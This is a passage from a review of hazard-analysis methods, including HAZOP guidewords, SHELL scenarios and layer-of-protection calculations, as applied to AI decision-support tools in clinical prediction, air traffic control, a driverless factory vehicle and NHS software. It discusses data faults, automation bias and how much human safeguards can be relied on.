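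The ranking can mislead the analysts too. If a feature is badly recorded, the model may learn to ignore it, and the feature will then rank low because of the fault the analysis should find. A feature that is a result of hypertension can rank too high, because it will look like an excellent predictor in training but will be absent in patients who have yet to develop the condition. The team noticed that some of their 20 features might be of this kind.

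In *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, Ozturk (2025) reversed the order for a later model of heart attack risk in people with type 2 diabetes, carrying out a SHARD analysis before modelling. Ozturk chose features from clinical guidance, so the selection no longer depended on a trained model's ranking. But Ozturk then dropped every feature with more than 10% of its values missing, so the selection still favoured features that clinics record routinely.

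### Reading the guidewords

HAZOP guidewords need some interpretation before they can be applied to a dataset of patient records. The last column shows how many of the six published rows use each guideword.

| Guideword | The team's reading | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| No, not | A feature or set of features is missing | 1 |
| Part of | Some data are missing and need compensation | 1 |
| More | The data are biased, for instance because one patient group is over-represented | 2 |
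| Less | There are fewer examples of a feature than good performance requires | 0 |
| Early, before | The feature is out of date by the time the condition appears | 1 (combined with "more") |
| Late, after | The patient's data come from too late in the illness to be useful for prediction | 0 |
| Reverse | The opposite diagnosis, a false positive or false negative | 0 |
| Instead | The wrong feature is used | 1 |
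| As well as | No interpretation | 0 |

"More" is a deviation only if someone has stated the intended amount, and the paper states no intent for the training data. If most people with type 2 diabetes in Bradford have a high BMI, a dataset made up mostly of such people represents them correctly. Their predominance is a fault only if the tool is meant to work equally well for thin patients, which seems to be what the team intended.

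The team found no use for "as well as", the guideword for unwanted additions. Yet they had removed duplicate records during data preparation, and they worried that patients with many visits might bias the model. Both problems would fit the guideword, as would the features that result from hypertension.

The guideword "Reverse" has different meanings in the paper and the slides. In the paper, it means that somebody receives the opposite diagnosis, which is a failure of the finished tool. In the slides, Ryan and colleagues define it as the opposite diagnosis being *included*, which suggests a wrong label in the training data. The second meaning suits this node better, and a row based on it might have led the team to examine their definition of "high risk".

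The rows also omit values that are wrong but plausible. The team says simple checks can catch a negative BMI but not a plausible error, and that they cannot compensate for such errors. SHARD's guideword "incorrect" would have prompted a row for such values.

### The body-mass-index rows

All six published rows list a discussion with the patient as a mitigation, so the last column gives only the other mitigations. The paper appears to swap the cause and effect in the second "more" row, so this table puts them in the usual order.

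| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Effect | Other mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No samples from an ethnic group | Few or no patients from that group | Model not properly trained or checked for a group with higher genetic risk | Expert reviews database; show clinician similar patients |
| Part of | BMI missing from some samples | Clinics record BMI inconsistently | Imputation biases the model, which performs poorly at high or low BMI | Bag imputation; collect BMI in future; show similar patients |
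| More | Too many patients with high BMI | Most patients examined had high BMI | Less accurate predictions at low BMI | Expert review; sample across all BMI ranges; show similar patients |
| More | Too many patients from one ethnic group | That group is genetically disposed to hypertension and dominates the data | Over-diagnosis in other groups | Expert review; show similar patients |
| Early, before and more | BMI out of date; patient's BMI had changed by diagnosis | Database not kept up to date, or sample taken from the wrong part of the history | Model underestimates the risk | Use samples from near the diagnosis; expert review |
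| Instead | BMI is no longer the most influential feature for some patients | Model behaves unusually | Wrong prediction | Show which features mattered in training and in this prediction |

Two of the rows are about ethnic groups and do not mention BMI. They show that it helps to apply guidewords to patients as well as features, since an engineer checking the BMI column for gaps would not notice that a whole group of people was absent. The worksheet treats absent groups and missing values separately, but they can combine. In work described by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers simulated gaps in real health records to mimic different levels of access to care. The gaps worsened predictions, including those of hypertension and diabetes, more for Black patients than for white patients.

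The mitigation for out-of-date BMI could create a new deviation. Samples from near the diagnosis contain a more relevant BMI, but they also come from late in the development of the illness, which is how the team interprets the guideword "late". A model trained on them may detect imminent hypertension well but predict it poorly six months ahead. A "late" row would have revealed this conflict, and the team could then have chosen a suitable interval before diagnosis.

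The team was already using bag imputation to train the model when they listed it as a mitigation. The worksheet gives a reason for using it, but the paper reports no change to the model as a result of the guideword analysis. The sepsis team, by contrast, retrained their model and counted again.

Ozturk later measured the effect of missing BMI values on a heart-attack model. Accuracy was 91.5% with no values missing, 89.9% with a tenth of the BMI values missing, 74.5% with a fifth missing and 56.3% with four fifths missing. These results support the team's concern about the "part of" row, although they come from a different model and illness. The drop at one fifth is surprisingly large, because if the gaps had affected only the patients whose BMI was missing, the model would have had to be wrong about more than nine in ten of them. Training on the incomplete data probably also made the model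 less accurate for the other patients.

### The clinician as a safeguard

The team included the conversation with the patient to emphasise that the clinician has other sources of information besides the tool. This is a strength of the workflow, but a conversation addresses some of the six deviations better than others. It can reveal that a patient has gained weight since their BMI was last recorded, but not that the training data contained too few people of the patient's ethnic group. None of the rows includes measuring the patient's blood pressure, which would be a more direct check.

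Four rows recommend showing the clinician similar patients from the training data, so that the clinician can see how those patients fared and judge whether the prediction makes sense. But these examples come from the same faulty data. If an ethnic group is absent, the tool can't show anyone from that group, and the nearest matches may be falsely reassuring because they look similar in every other respect. If BMI is missing from many records, the "similar" patient's BMI may be imputed rather than measured. The display would be safer if it indicated when there was no close match and marked imputed values.

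The "instead" row relies on the clinician to notice that BMI, which usually ranks first, no longer does. But the most influential feature can differ between patients for good reasons, so an unusual ranking is a weak warning, and the row includes no guidance on how the clinician should respond.

No published row covers a user deviation, such as misreading the explanation or skipping the conversation for lack of time. The team could reasonably leave these deviations out of the chosen node, which ends where training begins. But every row relies on the clinician, which is harder to justify when the team did not analyse these deviations anywhere.

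The gap matters most for false negatives, which the team itself rated as more dangerous than false positives. Ozturk points out that a wrong "low risk" result from the heart-attack model may never lead to a clinical review, whereas a wrong "high risk" result probably will. A clinician about to prescribe a drug has a reason to check the result, but a low-risk result gives them a reason to move on to the next problem.

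### The team's own doubts

Ryan Conmy and colleagues question several of their own mitigations. They cannot show clinicians raw training records, because those belong to real patients, so they would have to anonymise the records first. One method is k-anonymity, which blurs details until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. They do not know whether the anonymised examples would still be useful. The details that identify a patient, such as age and ethnic group, are often the ones a clinician needs to judge whether two patients are alike.

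They also doubt that an expert could effectively review such a large database by hand, and say some automation would be necessary. Four of the six rows depend on this review. A program could easily count patients by ethnic group and BMI range, but someone would still have to decide which groups to count and how many patients are enough.

Their clinical expert raised a more basic objection to filling gaps, which is that a missing value can itself be a sign of trouble. The patient may have stayed away from the clinic because of another illness, though the gap may also just reflect poor record-keeping. Imputation replaces the gap with a likely value and so removes the clue. The team suggests that the clinician might recover it by talking with the patient, and that a model able to use it might need to be more complex.

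Later research supports the expert. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) used a model that predicts bloodstream infections in hospital patients, and found that marking which values were missing generally worked better than imputing them. The paper also cites a finding that, for many laboratory tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did. But it warns that the pattern of missing values can become uninformative when clinics change their routines, for example if nurses must start ticking a box at every check. Digitale (2025) likewise found that traditional imputation may not be the best choice for prediction models, and that the amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing. Bag imputation is therefore a weaker mitigation than the "part of" row suggests, especially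 when more than half the values are missing.

Finally, the team notes that the data used for an actual prediction may need a similar analysis, for instance when a patient's record lacks an important feature. A BMI missing from one training record may have almost no effect, but one missing from the current patient's record could change that patient's result. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2025), a survey of clinicians in French trauma centres, notes that imputing values or discarding incomplete records is often impractical when making a prediction. A team applying the guideword "no" to the patient's current BMI would have to decide whether the tool should withhold its prediction, predict without BMI, or ask the clinician to weigh and measure the patient first.

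## Workshop analyses of assistants for air traffic controllers and pilots

In HAIKU, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, pilots and air traffic controllers tried prototype AI assistants in simulators and then took part in HAZOPs of them. By contrast, no doctor had used the sepsis model when Jia and colleagues analysed it. People who have just used a tool should be good at spotting user deviations, but searches of the project's papers and reports did not find the HAZOP worksheets. The published findings on the best-documented assistant come from SHELL, a different method that the project applied to the same tool.

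### A tool that proposes the order on the runway

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a tool for control towers at single-runway airports. Arriving and departing aircraft must take turns on the runway, and the tower controller decides the order. ISA calculates an order and displays it as numbers on the electronic strips, the on-screen labels that each represent one aircraft.

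In one example, a Ryanair flight is due to land, then a KLM flight to take off, then a British Airways flight to land. The British Airways aircraft is flying faster than expected, which leaves the KLM flight too little time to take off. ISA moves the British Airways flight up to second place, marks the change with an arrow and gives a short reason if the controller asks for one.

Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, adds that ISA uses a neural network and a database of tens of thousands of landings at Alicante in Spain. The controller can reject a change or switch ISA off, but cannot adjust the factors ISA weighs. If the controller does nothing, the change takes effect after a short time. Presumably the change affects only the plan on the strips, and the controller still clears each aircraft to land or take off, since neither article describes ISA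 giving instructions to pilots.

This arrangement stretches the definition of a decision-support tool. A controller who overlooks a new sequence accepts it, unlike a doctor, who would not prescribe a recommended dose without noticing it. Controllers may well overlook a sequence, since some participants in the first round of simulations missed the arrows. Kirwan and colleagues say the arrows may need to be more apparent. They don't say how many people missed them, or whether the automatic change was already part of the design. Another mitigation would be to make the controller confirm each change, though this would add work when the tower is busy.

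### The review team and its diagram

A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another, leads each HAIKU review. The other members are the design owner, at least one AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the assistant in a simulation or mock-up. This team is better suited to finding user deviations than the sepsis group, which had neither a human-factors specialist nor a nurse. But the owner and developers have a stake in the design, and the team does not have to include an outsider. Each analysis typically takes one to five days, plus preparation.

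The team works from an operations sequence diagram, which shows in time order what the person and the AI each work out and do, and what information passes between them. Kirwan and colleagues use it to find points where the controller needs a signal, or where the controller and ISA may be working from different pictures of the traffic.

The steps of such a diagram can serve as nodes in a HAZOP because each has an actor, an intended result and a place in time. The table, which is not part of HAIKU's own analysis, illustrates this by applying SHARD guidewords to three steps of the British Airways example.

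| Node | Design intent | Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA sends the new order to the strips | The strips show the latest order | Omission | The old numbers stay on the screen | Controller plans to let KLM take off in a gap that has closed |
| Controller notices the new order | Controller sees it in time to object | Late | Controller sees the arrow after the change has taken effect | The order changes without anyone checking it |
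| Controller accepts or rejects the new order | A workable order stands and an unworkable one does not | Incorrect | Controller accepts an unworkable order | An aircraft has to abandon its landing, or two aircraft come too close |
| | | Incorrect | Controller rejects a workable order | KLM lacks time to take off, and the controller has to replan |

Only the first node is part of the software. The diagram also makes the guide word "late" easier to apply than it was for the sepsis model, where doctors disagreed about when to give the drug. Here the design sets the deadline, because the controller has to notice the change before it takes effect.

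### Three HAZOPs without published worksheets

HAIKU's method lists HAZOP, SHELL and STPA as candidates for testing how well a design copes with failures. (STPA looks for unsafe control actions and faulty feedback.) Kirwan and colleagues applied both HAZOP and SHELL to ISA, but their article gives only the SHELL results. Kirwan later reported that the project had also held HAZOPs on two cockpit assistants:

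- FOCUS helps a pilot flying alone after a sudden shock, such as a lightning strike, which can impair thinking for about 20 seconds. It detects the startle from sensors that measure breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, tracks the pilot's eyes, and highlights the instrument the pilot should be looking at.
- COMBI suggests up to three airports when a crew cannot land at their destination or their planned alternative. It takes less than a minute, while a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport.

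Kirwan describes the HAZOPs in one sentence, reporting that pilots and controllers with simulator experience took part but giving no nodes, guidewords, user deviations or design changes. The worksheets may be in a report on validating the project's safety, human-factors and security methods, which the European Commission lists among the public results on the project's CORDIS page, *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) also describes an STPA of the diversion assistant that was not yet finished.

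Kirwan considers HAZOP less structured than STPA but quick and insightful, including for systems with AI. Kirwan cites two works in support, the 2024 article, which does not include the HAZOP results, and a work by Single and colleagues on using AI to help carry out HAZOPs. Kirwan's four decades of experience in human factors give the opinion some weight, but readers cannot check it against a worksheet.

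### Four SHELL scenarios

SHELL is named after the parts of a working system it covers: software (procedures and rules, not computer code), hardware, environment and "liveware" (people). Analysts use it to consider how these parts interact and where the interactions could fail, but it has no guidewords to suggest how a step might go wrong. Kirwan and colleagues therefore paired it with the sequence diagram and worked through one scenario for each part.

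**Resequencing (software).** An aircraft suddenly speeds up and ISA changes the order. The team considered a controller who follows ISA and one who disagrees and starts resequencing the aircraft themselves. They concluded that ISA has to adapt to the controller's actions and that the controller has to stay aware of what ISA is doing, which are aims rather than specific design changes. They considered whether the controller followed ISA, but not whether ISA was right. A HAZOP would need both distinctions, because the controller's response is a user deviation only if they follow a wrong order or overrule a right one.

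**Lost connection (hardware).** The link between ISA and the controller's screen fails, so changes to the sequence no longer appear. Pumfrey described this kind of missed update, in which the old numbers still look normal. The team called for a reliable link and a way for the controller to always see whether the system is connected. They also warned against relying too heavily on ISA, but that warning won't help a controller much unless the screen shows the fault.

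**Unannounced traffic (environment).** Aircraft from a flying school appear on the radar without notice. They have no electronic strips, so ISA leaves them out of the sequence, and the controller has to create the strips by hand and fit them in. The team proposed a function that would place manually added strips in the sequence automatically. The controller would still have to create each strip, and until then ISA's sequence would omit an aircraft that may need the runway. A team applying the guideword "part of" to ISA's input data would probably have asked what the screen should show in the meantime. One answer would be a warning that an aircraft on the radar has no strip.

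**Handover (liveware).** ISA changes the sequence just as one controller is taking over from another, and the new controller has to build up a picture of the traffic immediately. The team concluded that the handover checklist needs a short briefing on ISA and that the new controller must be able to understand the current sequence at once. Neither measure deals with the time limit, so a change could still take effect while the two controllers are talking, before either has judged it. ISA could hold any pending change until the new controller has confirmed the handover, but the team would then have to consider what happens if the change is urgent.

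The scenarios cover circumstances that the published clinical worksheets largely leave out, such as a shift change and a screen that has stopped updating. This is probably in large part because a controller took part and the team used a diagram of the work. None of the four scenarios involves an error in how ISA calculates from the data it has. Kirwan and colleagues present them as examples, though, so the full analysis may have included one in which the neural network gets the order wrong.

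### What 165 questions add to a hazard workshop

HAIKU also checked its designs against a list of human-factors requirements. The list grew from 160 items in 2024 to 165 in Kirwan's 2025 article, which groups them into eight areas ranging from roles and responsibilities to training and staffing. Fifty-one overlap with guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Each requirement is phrased as a question. The review team answers "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and gives a reason. If the design falls short, the team looks for a change that would satisfy the requirement. In a preprint of the same article, Kirwan explains that questions suit a new field because nobody is yet certain of the best design, and that they encourage designers to find their own solutions.

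Between December 2023 and January 2025, the project applied the list to FOCUS, COMBI and ISA, usually in a full-day session with the design team. The FOCUS session raised 27 issues for the designers to consider or test. As a result, they worked on how the display shows whether FOCUS is on or off, and on whether its highlighting could interfere with other alerts in an emergency. They also added spoken prompts, such as "vertical speed!", to back up the highlighting. The session also led to a decision to use HAZOP to look for failures and ways to recover from them.

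The questions complement HAZOP well because many concern conditions that don't belong to any one node, such as whether the user has seen the AI give wrong advice during training, whether there are displays that don't depend on the AI, and whether there are enough skilled people to take over if it fails. A team going through a workflow step by step could easily miss these. The team can also use the questions to test an entry in the safeguard column. For example, "The controller checks the sequence" is a much stronger entry if the team can show that the advice arrives early enough for the controller to weigh it, which is another of Kirwan's requirements.

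A list of requirements is weaker than a HAZOP at identifying consequences. The missed arrows came up under a question about whether the user can tell when the AI has resolved the situation behind an alert. The team answered "yes" and noted the problem in the comments. In a HAZOP, they would have had to work out the consequence of the missed arrow, and might have found that the controller had accepted a sequence without seeing it.

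Other answers are also more favourable than the reasons given for them justify. One question covers both whether users avoid trusting the AI too much and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is "yes", although nobody had taught the users to recognise malfunctions. Pilots and controllers did not trust the assistants too much, which Kirwan attributes to their knowing that the assistants were prototypes. That reason would no longer apply once an assistant was in service.

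The answer to whether people can detect the AI's errors is also "yes". Pilots noticed when something was wrong, and the cause was usually a mistake in the assistant's database. But an error that nobody noticed would not appear in such an account unless the experimenters had planted it. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in their mammogram study, so they could count how many the readers accepted. Kirwan gives no such count for any of the three assistants.

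Two comments from users suggest deviations that a future HAZOP should examine. Controllers said they would probably use ISA when their workload was high. They would then have the least time to check it, and the reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise link mental overload to automation bias. Many users said that a single serious mistake would permanently destroy their trust and make them stop using the assistant. If so, one wrong recommendation could lead them to reject many correct ones later.

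Kirwan acknowledges that HAZOP and similar methods currently lack a way to predict how a particular AI will fail, as well as knowledge of how people fail when they work with it. "Complacency" is a catch-all term, and analysts cannot yet predict from a design when it will occur. Kirwan suggests studying people and AI together in simulations that last for months. The HAIKU trials were much smaller, with five pilots in the first FOCUS trial, 12 in the second and 12 for COMBI.

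All three assistants were prototypes, and the people who assessed them were mostly members of the project. The design teams found the reviews useful and made changes because of them, which is good evidence that designers will accept the method. However, Kirwan does not report whether any of these changes reduced errors. A simple test would be to repeat the ISA simulation with more prominent arrows and count how many changes controllers miss.

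### SafeTeam's questions and its verdict on bow-ties

SafeTeam, another European aviation project, developed a risk assessment for designers with little or no expertise in human factors. In SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), analysts divide the work into small operations and record who performs each one and which others it affects. They then add columns for risks and design measures. The resulting table resembles a HAZOP worksheet with operations as nodes, but SafeTeam uses lists of questions instead of guidewords. The lists cover four types of task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. For a decision, for example, the analysts consider what might happen if the person and the AI disagree. Because SafeTeam offers the questions as inspiration, a team could skip one that would have exposed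 a hazard.

The worked example is a tool that predicts whether an aircraft's approach to landing will become unstable. A false alarm can make the crew abandon a safe landing, which has its own risks, and a missed warning can make a dangerous approach seem safe. The entry for design measures against these false predictions is "To be decided". Five of the seven rows list complacency in the pilot who monitors the instruments, with training as the proposed mitigation. Kirwan warns that training does not easily fix either complacency or automation bias. Like the automation-bias entries in Jia's table, these rows don't give the circumstances that would make the problem likely.

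SafeTeam later examined bow-tie diagrams, which Jia and colleagues had used to combine their causes and safeguards. According to SafeTeam's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), 21 project members spent two days trying the method at a workshop run by the UK Civil Aviation Authority. They concluded it was unsuitable for higher levels of automation because its straight lines from cause to consequence could not represent systems that learn or the ways people and machines affect each other.

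The same objection could apply to HAZOP, whose rows also run from cause to consequence. SafeTeam does not discuss HAZOP as an alternative, but that is a weak argument against HAZOP, because the alternatives it does discuss include fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its causes in a similarly linear way. SafeTeam also does not report applying a bow-tie and another method to the same assistant to compare which hazards each one missed.

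## Worksheets from industry and from health tools in service

Five HAZOP rows for a driverless factory vehicle are public, unlike HAIKU's. They appear in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a conference presentation from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The vehicle carries raw materials to machines and collects the finished parts. It navigates with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and AI makes all the steering and speed decisions.

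The vehicle moves without waiting for anyone to accept a recommendation, so it is not a decision-support tool. Chambers also calls the worksheet "conceptual" and names no factory, vehicle model or workshop team. The rows show how an experienced safety specialist would adapt HAZOP, but they do not record a team's findings from applying it. HSE funded the work, though the slides do not necessarily reflect its policy.

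### New guidewords

Chambers argues that HAZOP suits systems that behave predictably and misses faults specific to AI, such as poor training data and concept drift. Concept drift occurs when conditions change after training, so what the model learned no longer holds. The worksheet therefore uses five new guidewords: "misinterpretation", "bias amplification", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure".

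"Misinterpretation" adds little to SHARD's "incorrect". "Bias amplification" and "generalisation failure" are reasons a model might go wrong, which would go in the causes column of an ordinary HAZOP. They may still help the people Chambers has in mind, traditional engineers working alongside AI specialists, by reminding them where to look.

"Overconfidence" and "drift" are more useful additions. A model's stated confidence is separate from its answer and can be wrong even when the answer is right. Drift happens over months, so a team applying SHARD to one message at a time could easily miss it. The sepsis team had a similar gap to fill when it compared one dose with the next.

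The table shows two rows from Chambers's worksheet as columns. The last line, which is not part of the worksheet, illustrates a hypothetical case in which a person drives the vehicle remotely and the AI only advises whether the path is clear.

| | Misinterpretation | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Navigation system | Path planning |
| Parameter | Sensor input | Model confidence |
| Deviation | Vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Vehicle is too sure it will clear an obstacle and attempts a risky manoeuvre |
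| Causes | Glare; sensor calibration drifts | Nobody has properly validated the confidence scores; model does not quantify uncertainty |
| Consequences | Collision with a structure or person; production stops | Collision; damaged goods; system locks out |
| Safeguards | Remote override; emergency stop buttons | Human supervision; limits on where the vehicle can go |
| Actions | Check sensor data in real time; test in more environments | Explain confidence scores; allow for uncertainty when planning a path |
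| If the AI only advised a driver | Driver sees "clear" and drives into the obstacle, or distrusts a correct "clear" and stops for nothing | Driver sees "98% sure" and does not look at the camera picture |

In the driverless version, a supervisor watches the vehicle and can override it. If the AI instead advises a driver, the driver who follows that advice could cause the collision as well as prevent it. This is also the doctor's position in the dose worksheet, so the team would need a separate node for the driver's decision.

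The recommended action against overconfidence, explaining the score, would also need to be reconsidered. It may help engineers improve a driverless vehicle, but given what Romeo and Conti report about explanations, showing a driver the camera picture before the advice would be a more direct safeguard.

### Multiplying the safeguards

HAZOP lists safeguards without saying whether they are enough. Chambers addresses that question with layer-of-protection analysis, which engineers often carry out after a HAZOP. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

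f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, p₁ to pₙ are the safeguards' probabilities of failure, and f is the frequency of the accident. Engineers compare f with a target. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely.

In Chambers's first case, concept drift causes a navigation error once every ten years, and four safeguards stand between the error and a collision.

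| Safeguard | Probability of failure | Errors still uncorrected, per year | Chambers's comment on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.1 | – |
| Vehicle detects its own abnormal behaviour and enters a safe state | 0.1 | 0.01 | May fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Remote operator overrides the vehicle | 0.1 | 0.001 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and speed of response |
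| Second collision-avoidance system, using lidar | 0.01 | 0.00001 | Different sensor and algorithm make a shared failure less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | 0.000001 | Independent of the AI software |

The result is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000.

Now suppose that the remote operator always goes along with the faulty AI, perhaps because the operator's screen shows the same false picture. Chambers does not work out this case, but it only requires changing the operator's probability of failure from 0.1 to 1:

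0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year

The frequency rises tenfold, to exactly the target. If the operator fails with probability p, the frequency is 0.00001 × p, so the entire margin in the published figure comes from assuming that the operator catches nine errors in ten.

The emergency stop is wired independently of the AI, but an operator still has to decide to press it. If this is the same operator, who believes the vehicle is safe, both safeguards fail together and the frequency becomes 0.0001 a year, ten times the target. Chambers's figures imply that the two human safeguards fail together once in a hundred times. The design would still meet the target if they failed together no more than once in ten times. Someone standing near the vehicle might well do better than a remote operator, since they can see where it is going.

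Chambers warns that analysts cannot assume safeguards around AI are independent, yet the calculation multiplies their probabilities as if they were. The slides give no source for those probabilities. In a companion table, Chambers scores faults for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The vision system's misreading of its surroundings gets 7 for detection, which on the usual ten-point scale means that the current controls, including human monitoring, would probably miss it. This fault is not identical to the one in the calculation, but its score is hard to reconcile with an operator who catches 90% of errors.

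Chambers's second case, in which a person steps into the vehicle's path, has a stricter target of once in a million years and a calculated result of once in ten million years. Its four safeguards, none of which needs an operator, are the vehicle's own fault detection, laser scanners that force a stop, the second lidar system and physical barriers.

An advisory tool rarely has so many layers after the person's decision. The initiating event would be wrong advice, which could happen far more often than the vehicle's once in ten years. At ten times a year, it would be a hundred times more frequent. The first safeguard would be the user's check. The analyst would need a measured probability for it, for instance from a simulation with planted errors, because the rest of the calculation depends on it.

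### Advisory tools in industry

Industry uses AI in work that affects safety. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) set out to document such uses in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*. They identified over 250 current and potential uses from companies' own survey answers, according to *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Two of the four main areas were maintenance and controlling process plant.

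Searches found no published worksheets from guideword analyses of advisory machine-learning tools in process plants, maintenance, rail, shipping or energy. Companies may have done such analyses and kept them private. Some other work applies AI to HAZOP. For example, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tested whether a language model could help to analyse a portable water-production system.

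### Hazard logs and safety cases in England

In England, two standards require health organisations and their suppliers to record hazards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and other organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates their origins to 2009 and their current versions to 2018.

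Under each standard, an experienced clinician leads the work as clinical safety officer. The team produces a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its possible effects, controls and risk rating. The rating combines the severity and likelihood of harm, and the team rates each hazard before and after adding controls. The team then uses the log in a safety case report to argue that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The manufacturer writes the first log, and the hospital should adapt it to its own wards, staff and other software.

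A hazard log lists the hazards a team found, whether by HAZOP or another method. A full HAZOP record also includes the deviations the team considered and dismissed.

Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to impose a stricter duty to comply, including on suppliers. NHS England accepts that the current versions do not adequately cover AI. Its consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

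Many organisations do not follow the standards they have. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) describes a survey of 239 hospital trusts and regional health boards, made through freedom of information requests. Of the 14,848 digital technologies in use, AI or otherwise, 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% had full documented assurance. The 211 organisations that responded had on average about one full-time safety officer each, or roughly 70 technologies per officer, and many officers also had other duties. The survey did not cover general practice.

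### How teams find hazards in practice

For *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT* (2016), Habli, White and colleagues held three one-day workshops with 19 clinicians, 12 engineers, two researchers and a patient representative, then reviewed the safety case reports for 20 systems. They found two opposite faults in how teams described hazards. Some entries were purely technical, such as "network unavailability", and did not say how a patient might come to harm. Others, such as "wrong prescription", were so general that they could apply to any hospital.

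Many hospitals adopted the manufacturer's log with little change. Participants blamed late starts, lack of money and a view of the work as box-ticking. Copying the log is especially risky for a decision-support tool because the manufacturer doesn't know which local checks could stop a user deviation from reaching the patient.

Engineers were also more comfortable imagining failures that had not yet happened, while clinicians concentrated on problems they had already met. Guidewords could help clinicians by prompting them to discuss failures that nobody has seen. But the most common method was what-if analysis combined with "user stories". The UK Ministry of Defence describes a structured version of what-if analysis in which any team member can ask a "what if?" question, with checklists at the end of each category. This is quicker than a HAZOP, but the ministry considers it best for fairly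 simple failures and says that teams mostly use it to supplement more structured methods.

### The SMART pilot

*Development and Piloting of a Software Tool* (Habli, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes the Safety Modelling, Assurance and Reporting Toolset (SMART), a program meant to fix the vague descriptions. The pilot covered electronic prescribing and allergy records in three hospitals. The prescribing system did not use machine learning, but the analysis combined a clinical workflow with SHARD guidewords, as several of the same researchers later did for sepsis.

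The team consisted of three consultants, two nurses, two pharmacists, two safety engineers, two researchers and two engineers from the supplier. In eight workshops, one of them for planning, they did the following:

1. They redrew the prescribing process as clinicians carry it out. The existing diagrams went down to the level of mouse clicks, which distracted from the care of the patient.
2. They listed 18 software functions and linked each to the clinical steps and settings in which staff use it.
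3. They sorted hazards into types: wrong choice of drug, dose, route, time or patient, with a separate type for allergies.
4. They applied the SHARD guidewords to each type.
5. They attached each resulting hazard to a step, a setting and a software function, and then recorded its causes, effects, controls and risk.

The software would not accept a hazard without a clinical step and setting. "Wrong dose" alone was therefore not enough, whereas "wrong dose of insulin prescribed for a pregnant woman with diabetes in a maternity ward" would be. For the choice of drug, the guidewords gave these results:

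| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | Prescriber intends a drug but the system issues no prescription |
| Commission | System issues a prescription nobody intended |
| Early | Not applicable; the team covered early signing under "commission" |
| Late | Not applicable; the team covered late signing under "omission" |
| Incorrect | Wrong drug; duplicate drug; drug that interacts badly with another |

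The design intent is much clearer for an electronic prescribing system than it was for sepsis. The system should carry out what the prescriber intends, so the team can compare the prescription with that intention and could declare wrong clinical decisions out of scope. A machine-learning adviser influences the intention itself, so an analysis with the same scope would exclude every user deviation. Even in the pilot, the scope was hard to keep to. When the clinicians estimated the risk of a wrong drug, they included the risk from their own decisions because they could not separate it from the risk due to software.

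The team's second problem was rating the risk. A patient who receives a drug they are allergic to will probably have a mild rash or no reaction, but may die. The standard table allows one severity and one likelihood for each hazard, and the team wanted to divide the categories further. The same problem would arise with a wrong dose recommendation that is usually harmless but occasionally fatal.

The analysis produced no significant new controls. Habli and colleagues ask whether it was necessary, and answer that it showed why existing controls mattered and which ones the hospitals should monitor. For example, the software made it awkward to type a drug name as free text instead of choosing it from a list. After the analysis, the team could see why hospitals should keep counting how often prescribers typed the name anyway. This is a modest result for the work of 13 people, and few hospitals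 could repeat the analysis for each of about 70 technologies.

### A prostate-cancer tool in hospitals

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published example of a safety case for a machine-learning tool in NHS use. It covers Paige Prostate Suite, which helps pathologists examine tissue samples. The team mapped the clinical workflow, identified hazards, analysed the risks using bow-tie diagrams and built a safety case. They mention HAZOP as one possible way of identifying hazards. Two of the seven authors work for Paige, the manufacturer, and others work for one of the hospitals.

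They did this after regulators had approved the tool because, they argue, approval cannot anticipate how each hospital will use it. For example, American regulators approved the detection module as a second reader, which a pathologist consults after reaching a diagnosis. British approval also allows pathologists to consult it while they examine the slide. The hospitals chose this arrangement, so a pathologist can click an "AI button" at any point in the review. In the sepsis workflow, by contrast, the doctor chose a dose before seeing the model's.

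If the software flags a slide as suspicious for cancer, it marks only the most suspicious spot and offers an overlay that fogs the tissue it classifies as harmless. A HAZOP team could derive user deviations from this display. The pathologist might study the marked spot and miss a second tumour elsewhere, fail to examine the fogged tissue, or skim a slide on which the software found nothing. One safeguard would be to keep the button that displays the results inactive until the pathologist has recorded a first opinion, although this would lengthen the review.

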